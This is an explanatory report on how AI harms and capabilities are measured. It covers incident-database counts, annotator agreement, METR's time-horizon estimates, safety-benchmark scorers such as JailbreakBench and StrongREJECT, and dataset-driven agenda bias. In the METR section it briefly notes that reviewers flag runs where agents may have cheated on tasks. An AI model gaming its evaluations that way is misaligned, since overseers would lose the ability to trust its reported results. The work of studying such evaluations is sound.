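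The AI Index's figures rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.554. If the chance of being recorded stayed the same, exposure and harm per use must together account for that factor. If exposure grew by a factor of 1.5, harm per use rose by about 4% (1.554 / 1.5 = 1.036). If exposure doubled, harm per use fell by about 22%. If exposure doubled and editors also became 20% more likely to record each case, harm per use fell by about 35%. These exposure figures are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the world's total exposure to AI. The two counts are therefore compatible with AI becoming slightly more dangerous per use or much safer.

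The counts for past years also change, because the database keeps adding incidents to them, as Stanford HAI notes. Of the first 122 entries on Atherton's list of additions from summer 2026, 37 concern events from 2025 and only four concern events from 2024. Adding these to the Index's totals gives 237 incidents for 2024 and 399 for 2025, which raises the increase between the two years from 55% to 68%. Six of the 37 come from the search of Kosovo's press.

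The OECD monitor also shows a steep rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and Stanford HAI compares the two collections. Their methods differ, but they could still be wrong in the same way because both depend on the news. Both counts would rise if people used AI more or journalists wrote about it more. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the amount of coverage, but it is not a rate of harm, because it would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' profits.

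Real rates require a separate measure of exposure. Self-driving cars come closest to having one, because American law requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two quite different estimates of its market share, but the mileage estimate would have to be badly wrong for the crash rate to have risen.

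Their chatbot estimate is much weaker. They wanted to know how many conversations between American users and chatbots involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No public source reports these figures, so they started from OpenAI's statement that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to all major chatbots and estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated that 2.4 million of these went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, total harm rose by about two thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half.

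That fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The team estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's published results, which it read as about 60% for most of the period and 8% by the end of 2025. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. After modeling the uncertainty, the team put the probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew at 59%, and the probability that the data support no classification at 32%. The example shows that a raw count can mislead, but it is not good evidence that chatbots became safer.

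Two of the paper's seven authors, McGregor of the AI Incident Database and Mylius of the MIT tracker, keep such counts themselves. The authors warn against reading the counts as rates but still consider them useful as a minimum, because the true number of harms is unlikely to be lower than the number a database has documented.

### How consistently people label incidents

Many of the more interesting claims about incidents are about what kind they are or how serious they are, so they depend on how annotators label them. Annotators can choose different labels even when they read the same reports. Paeth and colleagues say that repeated revisions of the CSET definitions reduced this disagreement but never eliminated it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

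A database may have no label for the group a researcher wants to study. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers in two databases in August 2024. The OECD monitor had a label for affected workers, which software had applied to 600 American incidents since January 2023. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and found 57 that qualified. The two counts cover different periods, and 35% of the OECD's 600 were threats of future harm, which Ledford excluded from the other count. Removing them leaves about 390, still nearly seven times as many. A policymaker could get a very different impression of how often AI harms workers depending on which database they used.

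Editors can also apply a label to reports that don't fit its definition. In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official responses from the companies responsible for an incident. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not fit the definition. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators.

To measure consistency, researchers usually ask two people to label the same items separately and then calculate a kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction is necessary because two people who label almost everything "minor" will agree most of the time without exercising any judgement. For ordered categories, such as levels of severity, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It squares the gap between the two ratings of each item,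 takes the average, and compares it with the average for randomly paired ratings:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap under random pairing)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two people rate ten incidents from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe). They both give eight incidents a 1 and the ninth a 3, but the first person gives the tenth a 3 and the second gives it a 2. The average squared gap between their ratings is 0.1, compared with 1.06 if the ratings were paired at random, so kappa is 0.91. If the second person had given the tenth incident a 1, the two averages would be 0.4 and 1.04, and kappa would drop to 0.62. The raters agree on nine of the ten incidents in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because their one disagreement is larger.

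A language model labels the incidents in the MIT tracker. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether the model's labels are as consistent as those of experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents and labelled them using the same instructions as the model. They rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, and their agreement on these 100 ratings was "fair" by the usual convention (kappa = 0.31). Their agreement on each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, was "moderate" (kappa = 0.56).

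MIT points out that with only ten incidents, changing the label of one moves the rate of exact agreement on the EU scale by ten percentage points, and can move kappa by more. The 100 severity ratings also provide less information than 100 independent ratings would, because they come from the same two people reading the same ten cases. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten types of harm, so most of the ratings are probably the same, and in that case a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. The true level of agreement on severity could therefore be well above or below 0.31. Still, the pilot gives no reason to trust a chart of "severe" incidents over time without knowing who decided which incidents were severe.

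After the separate reviews, the two experts resolved their disagreements over labels, and MIT compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. On the EU risk levels, four models did worse than chance. The team then clarified the instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five sets of labels.

This standard was fairly easy to meet. MIT compared each model with a consensus but compared the experts with each other, and it is generally easier to agree with a consensus because individual slips have been corrected. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then reported success. It plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside to check the results.

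Agreement appears to be higher on what kind of harm occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model label incidents by type of risk, who suffered the harm and which company was responsible. On 100 incidents, it reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human coder. The labels followed a detailed codebook and did not cover severity. Trends in types of incident therefore deserve more confidence than trends in severity, provided that the database contains a fair sample of incidents.

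### What later studies inherit

The MIT tracker covers only incidents that the AI Incident Database's editors accepted. Those incidents are not a fair sample, and better labels cannot make them one. The tracker's results have appeared in *Time* and the 2026 *World Disasters Report*. A reader of its charts could easily mistake what a search of Kosovo's press turned up for a wave of election manipulation.

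Some researchers design their studies around this problem. Richards and colleagues state that their 962 incidents are not representative and come almost exclusively from English-language media. They compare similar incidents to ask why some led to a response from the company or the authorities and others did not, rather than estimating how common each harm is. Selection can still distort such a comparison, but far less than it distorts a count of incidents.

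Selection also affects research that compares incidents with corporate disclosures. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched their merged incidents to 18,229 filings from 328 companies. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation and damage to the news media.

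Merging three databases gave the team many more cases but did not remove the bias the databases share. The team acknowledges that all three miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI is not among them because it had no filings of the kind used for matching, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

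The finding that half of the incidents went undisclosed depends on the mix of harms in the databases. Only 169 of the 1,901 incidents are social system harms, a diffuse kind of harm that the six filters tend to remove. If the databases had caught twice as many of them and companies had disclosed them just as rarely, the undisclosed share would rise from 50% to 54%. With ten times as many, it would be about 71%. The contrast between disclosure rates of 67% and 2% would not change in either case, so it is the safer result. It could still be misleading if the system failures that reach the news are also the ones most likely to worry investors. For example, few AI failures attract as many reporters as a Tesla crash, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents.

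## How benchmark builders choose tasks and score answers

The number of incidents in a database depends on what journalists notice and what editors accept. Benchmark builders can test any available model without waiting for an incident. But the same model can get a different result depending on which tasks they include, what they count as a good answer, and who or what they use to grade it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how burglars get past locks, and the chatbot explains the principle without giving usable steps. One team might leave this question out of its safety test. A second might include it and pass the answer because nobody could use it to pick a lock. A third might follow the second team's rule but have a language model do the grading, and the model misclassifies the explanation as instructions and fails the answer.

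### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a good case for studying how benchmark builders choose tasks, because METR publishes its data and code and outsiders have redone the calculation. It is also one of the most influential numbers in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's chart helped inspire calls to slow down AI development, including by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the well-known AI 2027 forecast considered METR's test the best one for extrapolating to very capable AI.

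*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Before the revision of November 2026, METR measured it with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These were 66 short tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and RE-Bench, a set of five optimisation problems from AI research.

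To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

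Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the chance p that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting the curve finds the values of h and β that best match the results. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. β describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. Some models have much shallower curves. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model that March, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

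A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind METR includes.

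### How the mix of tasks moves the horizon

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic check, and a one-hour horizon on messy ones. Let β be 1 for both, and let the mix of tidy and messy tasks be the same at every length. If half the tasks are tidy, the overall horizon is four hours. At that length the agent completes 80% of the tidy tasks, or 1/(1 + 4/16), and 20% of the messy ones, or 1/(1 + 4/1), which averages to 50%. Other mixes give very different answers:

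| Share of tasks that are tidy | Success on tidy tasks at the horizon | Success on messy tasks at the horizon | Overall 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 37% | 1.7 hours |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 4 hours |
| 75% | 63% | 10% | 9.2 hours |

The agent is the same in every row, but its horizon is more than five times as long in the last row as in the first.

METR designed its older tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software could check, so nearly all of them were tidy. METR itself reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the sixteenfold gap in the example is not extreme.

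METR recalculated every horizon without its 34 public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts on four of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0–50%.

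Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the public tasks. METR thinks this is more likely because the model is good at optimisation problems, and a few tasks can have a large effect, than because of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Either way, nearly five hours of the leading model's horizon depended on METR's decision to include a handful of problems.

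### Few tasks at the long end

A few tasks matter so much because long tasks are scarce. None of the 228 tasks in the suite takes a human more than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than twice the length of any task in the suite. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

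With so few long tasks to constrain the curve, results on short tasks can affect the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures produces a shallower curve, which drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve, which reaches 50% at a shorter one. But the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

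METR also made a mistake with a similar effect. Until March 2026, its calculation included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When METR then tried other reasonable curves, some lowered these models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and doubled their 80% horizons. Even so, METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

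### Whether human time measures difficulty

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One statistical correction for this would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

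Another plausible correction points in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, leaving out people who worked on a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

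The growth rate is much more robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, though. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

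The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used AI systems' results to estimate how hard each task was for them, then compared this with how long the task took humans. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian propose a different curve that predicts results better, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

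Any particular horizon is therefore best treated as accurate to within a factor of about two, and as less accurate for the best models. A claim that horizons on this kind of task have grown several-fold within a year is much safer, because none of these corrections comes close to removing the trend.

### What the November 2026 revision changed

METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that even its expanded task suite was nearly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues revised the suite in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every four months on the earlier chart. This means roughly tenfold growth over a year instead of eightfold, so the revision extended the scale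 a long way without changing the trend much.

Most human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas 71% of tasks in the old one had a measured time. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive, but relying on estimates makes the long end of the chart depend more on METR's judgement of how long the work would take. Based on METR's own figures, such estimates appear to be noisier than measurements.

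The revision also added tasks that software cannot grade, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR found none of the models' designs useful, but Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by these results, according to Newsroom America. There are only a few such tasks, though, so they provide little evidence of how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

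The harshest recent criticism is that the tasks in both suites differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) argues that benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, which leaves out the messiness of real jobs. He compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

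The ratios deserve less weight than the direction of the difference. Naam compared the internal data with time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index, not with METR's direct measurements of the same models. Employees may also ask for things that no one could do, though Naam responds to this objection. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on those in METR's original suite. One would expect this if the original suite contained mostly tidy tasks and the employees' requests were mostly messy.

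METR chooses which models to test as well as which tasks to use. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement, and METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### What counts as a correct answer

Benchmark builders must decide what counts as success, even on a tidy task. For most of METR's tasks, a program checks the result. In follow-up work, METR instead graded agents on the overall quality of their work, and they performed substantially worse. A grader judging overall quality can fail code that passes every test but that no one would want to use.

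Human reviewers can also overrule the automatic check. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR sometimes has to repair tasks, and it cites the risk of broken tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon.

Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that scored 97% would have to give some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them in training. An error of this size hardly affects conclusions when models score around 40%, but near the top of the scale it can hide the difference between a good model and a perfect one, or rank the good model higher.

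For safety tests there is often no answer key at all. Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful depends on where one draws the line, and builders draw it in different places. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five popular benchmarks of whether language models comply with harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree. Their scoring rules are very different:

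| Benchmark | What the grader looks for | Average result with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | The answer raises an ethical concern | 57% unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | The answer complies with a request that violates policy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.5 out of 5 |
| JailbreakBench | The answer contains specific harmful details | 20% unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | The answer is not a refusal, and is specific and convincing, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.21 out of 1 |
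| ForbiddenQuestions | The model gives some level of answer | 97% unsafe |

### Swapping the prompts and the graders

These averages don't show whether the benchmarks' results differ because of their prompts or their grading. To find out, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (the grading model and its instructions, scale and threshold). They then used every scorer to grade the answers to every set of prompts, for 25 combinations.

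They tested 13 open models. Four were widely used chat models, three were versions altered to stop them refusing requests, and six were popular adaptations, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer. Any difference between scorers on the same prompts therefore comes from the grading, not the models.

ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer labelled 97% of the answers to the benchmark's prompts unsafe. For the same answers, the figure was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. Depending on the scorer, a reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that these models answer almost any harmful question or that they rarely give dangerous help.

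Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected results more than changing the prompts. For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed one and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05). The researchers call the comparison suggestive, which is fair. The evidence that scoring matters a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that it matters more than the prompts.

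A scorer combines two of the builder's choices, what counts as unsafe and who does the grading. The experiment was not designed to separate them, but some of its results can. HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, yet they labelled 35%, 29% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The difference must therefore come mostly from the grader's instructions and from the scale and threshold.

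The choice of grader can also affect scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite one earlier study in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted a grading model's preferences by up to 98%, and another in which automated graders overestimated the success rate of attacks on a model by a factor of three to four. Human graders would not fully solve the problem, since the two experts in MIT's pilot often disagreed about the severity of incidents.

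Changing the benchmark also changed the models' safety rankings, mainly in the middle of the table. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three altered models were always among the four least safe. One finance model's ranking spanned nine of the 13 positions, depending on the prompts and scorer. A medical model and another finance model each spanned six. These rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which labelled nearly everything unsafe and so barely distinguished between models.

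This pattern is a problem for the people most likely to need such a ranking, such as a hospital or bank choosing between two ordinary models. Which model looks safer may depend on the benchmark they consult. They wouldn't need a benchmark to know that a model altered to stop refusing is risky. However, all the models were open, and the four chat models were small by current standards. Leading commercial models could be easier or harder to rank.

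Scorers with strict, explicit rules gave the most consistent results. JailbreakBench's unsafe rates varied least across the five sets of prompts, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with about 14 for HarmEval and StrongREJECT. A strict rule may not suit every benchmark, though, because it can give consistent results and still miss some of the harm. JailbreakBench's rule requires specific harmful details, so it suits questions about making weapons better than it suits hate speech, which can be harmful without them.

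Consistency also depended on the prompts. The scorers disagreed most over answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its builders had selected with software that detects toxic language. They agreed more on prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose builders had looked for questions with specific answers. Many of the disputed answers were borderline, such as a general explanation of how someone could misuse surveillance cameras, or a refusal that went on to discuss the topic.

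### Whether safety tests measure safety

If two benchmarks both measure how well a model protects privacy, they should rank models in a similar order. Their privacy rankings should also be more similar to each other than to the same benchmark's rankings for fraud or hate speech. Otherwise, the privacy rankings reflect the benchmarks' general methods more than they reflect privacy. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed this test of construct validity in 1959, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied it to ten categories of harm.

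Only four categories passed, and even the best passed narrowly. Fraud and deception scores correlated at 0.84 on average between different benchmarks, and at 0.81 with scores for other harms in the same benchmark. Privacy failed, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.69. Political campaigning and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence failed almost as badly.

A good benchmark can fail this test, because a cautious model may refuse requests of every kind and so get similar results on different harms. That could explain the six narrow passes and failures among concrete harms such as fraud and malware, but not why benchmarks barely agree on which models are good at protecting privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so "privacy" may refer to different things in two benchmarks, but someone comparing the published scores would have the same problem.

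Reviews of the wider literature suggest that these five benchmarks are not unusual. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined 445 benchmarks of language models' capabilities. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's summary, nearly all had weaknesses in how their builders defined what they wanted to measure, turned it into a test, or supported their claims about the results.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of an event with its severity. They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks, using prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only two had designs that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour.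 Of the 210 benchmarks, 72 state which risks they leave out.

In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a rude joke can count as much as working instructions for a poison. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their builders' own judgement or labels from a language model, or have no stated basis.

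A failure rate also doesn't show how often users make the kind of request being tested. Suppose two companies use models that each give a harmful answer to 5% of a benchmark's prompts about self-harm. If one in 1,000 requests to the first company concerns self-harm, its model will give about 50 harmful answers per million requests. If the second company runs a counselling service where the share is one in 100, its model will give about 500. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use. This assumes that real users' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, which is uncertain.

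An older criticism is that safety benchmarks may largely measure general capability. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), as Khan and Hadfield-Menell recount, showed that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it. A developer could improve its safety score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

Those benchmarks can still be useful despite the correlation, because a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the score would then be poor evidence that a particular safety method works, and it could hide risks that grow with capability. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might be able to help design a weapon when the much older GPT-2 could not. A test on which more capable models always look safer would miss this. The 2024 result covers the models and benchmarks of its time, so today's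 safety scores may follow capability more or less closely.

### The case for an imperfect public test

Benchmark builders can reply that an imperfect public test is better than none. Without one, the public would have to rely on anecdotes and what AI companies choose to disclose. Yu and colleagues, though critical, accept that benchmarks reveal real weaknesses in AI systems and have clearly helped the field.

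The time horizon offers some support for this reply. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's chart to forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours, and Cotra guessed 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. By early March, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. By November, recent models could do tasks that take a person about a week. METR had changed its suite by then, so this is not a clean test of the forecast, but someone who dismissed the chart for its wide margins of error would probably have been further off.

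Public tests also let outsiders find faults. Because METR had released its data, Nguyen and Fithian could propose a better curve, and ErnestScribbler could include the failed human attempts. METR cannot release everything, since publishing all the tasks would risk contamination, but its published results were enough for critics to quantify their objections. Outsiders cannot do that with a developer's private safety test.

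The reply is weaker when builders publish a score without explaining how they graded the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want every safety score to come with the name and version of the grading model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold. They also warn that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to evaluate their most powerful models but don't define clearly enough what counts as valid evidence. A developer that wanted a good result could then pick its scorer after seeing the answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that choice could change the average unsafe rate it reports for the 13 models from 97% to 12%.

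## Cases in which a dataset steered research

A shared dataset can affect which questions researchers ask, as well as the answers they get. If a field's standard data on lending record each applicant's sex but not their religion, researchers will probably write many papers on sexism in lending and few on religious discrimination, however common each is.

Agenda bias is a lasting tilt in which questions a field studies, caused by what its shared datasets contain. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers collect and use data, that a dataset can also make a dubious question look respectable. In 2020, for example, the organisers of a German competition gave entrants short texts by students and asked them to reproduce a ranking of the students by IQ scores and grades. By setting this task, the organisers suggested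 that a few sentences are enough to predict IQ, and that IQ is worth predicting.

### How to recognise agenda bias

A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it came from, but it doesn't reduce agenda bias. A lending dataset with no column for religion can't support a study of religious discrimination, however many rows it has.

Agenda bias also differs from overfitting to a test, which happens when researchers tune their methods to a test's particular items. They are still studying the same question, but their scores overstate how well the methods would do on new items. Fresh items of the same kind would expose overfitting but not agenda bias, because researchers would still be studying the same question.

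Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers crowd into a topic because it is in the news, has funding, or has a clever new method. This can look the same as agenda bias in a count of papers. The difference should appear when the data change, since researchers who care about a topic will pursue it with whatever data they can get.

A convincing case that a dataset steered research needs three pieces of evidence: a feature of the dataset, a matching pattern in later research, and a change in that research after someone replaced or corrected the dataset. Without the third, existing interest in the problem could explain both the dataset and the research, since people tend to build datasets for problems that already interest them. The evidence below counts as strong if all three are present and no rival explanation fits as well, partial if the change is missing or ambiguous, and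 weak if the pattern is undocumented or has a better explanation.

None of the cases is strong by this standard. Several clearly show that a curator's choice changed the answers researchers reached, but it is harder to show that it changed which questions they asked.

### The UCI archive

Researchers have complained for more than thirty years about the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets that dates from 1987. In 1992 the editor of the journal *Machine Learning* objected that people used the archive's datasets to calculate accuracy without regard to any larger purpose. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, repeated the objection and added that the archive had drawn too much effort into classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting a number), and away from other problems.

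Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 ICML, a leading conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 55 used UCI data, and 34 used only UCI data, artificial data or both. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff writes that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

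These numbers show that the archive was popular, but not that it steered research. Wagstaff did not count how many papers were about classification, or check whether UCI users favoured it more than other researchers did. Of the 148 papers, 93 used no UCI data, and at least 92 of those also failed to interpret their results. This is the only comparison the numbers allow, and it suggests that the archive was not the cause. Wagstaff's own explanation, that reviewers did not ask for interpretation, is better.

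This case is weak evidence of agenda bias, because classification is also easy to score. Researchers might have favoured it whichever archive they used, and then donated classification datasets because those were what they had.

### Adult and the $50,000 line

Adult, one of the archive's most popular datasets, is a better example of a dataset steering research. It contains 48,842 rows from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Each row describes a person's age, sex, race, education, work and other attributes, which are used to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), Adult's creators intended it to test how well machine learning works on socially relevant data.

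Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether software treats some groups worse than others, began using Adult in about 2009, partly because it records race and sex. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that the dataset had appeared in more than 300 fairness papers by 2021. Two widely used fairness software packages include it as a standard example.

The $50,000 threshold greatly affected how accuracy differed between groups. In 1994, about 76% of Americans earned less than that, as did 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women. A program that predicted that everybody earned less would therefore have been right more often for Black people and women than for the whole population. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in a standard model trained on Adult, which was correct for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Machine learning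 models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd dataset for studying that problem.

To see how much Adult's $50,000 income threshold affected results, Ding and colleagues traced the original census records, rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. At each threshold they tested three methods of achieving demographic parity, which requires a model to give the favourable prediction to the same share of each group. The methods reduced accuracy by much more when the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. Earlier studies that used Adult to measure this loss of accuracy had therefore measured it at a threshold where it was unusually small.

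Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of 36 datasets in 142 papers for *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, to see whether fairness datasets limit the questions researchers ask. They compared the personal characteristics in the data with those that anti-discrimination laws and human rights treaties protect. None of the datasets recorded religion or political opinion. Three recorded disability or health, but no paper used that information to check for discrimination.

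Many datasets contained some measure of poverty, but researchers still seldom treated poor people as a group that software might mistreat. Simson and colleagues partly blame the habit of using wealth as the outcome to predict, as in Adult. A researcher who uses Adult in the standard way will ask whether a model misjudges women's incomes. Asking whether the same model discriminates against people with low incomes would make little sense, because it is built to identify them.

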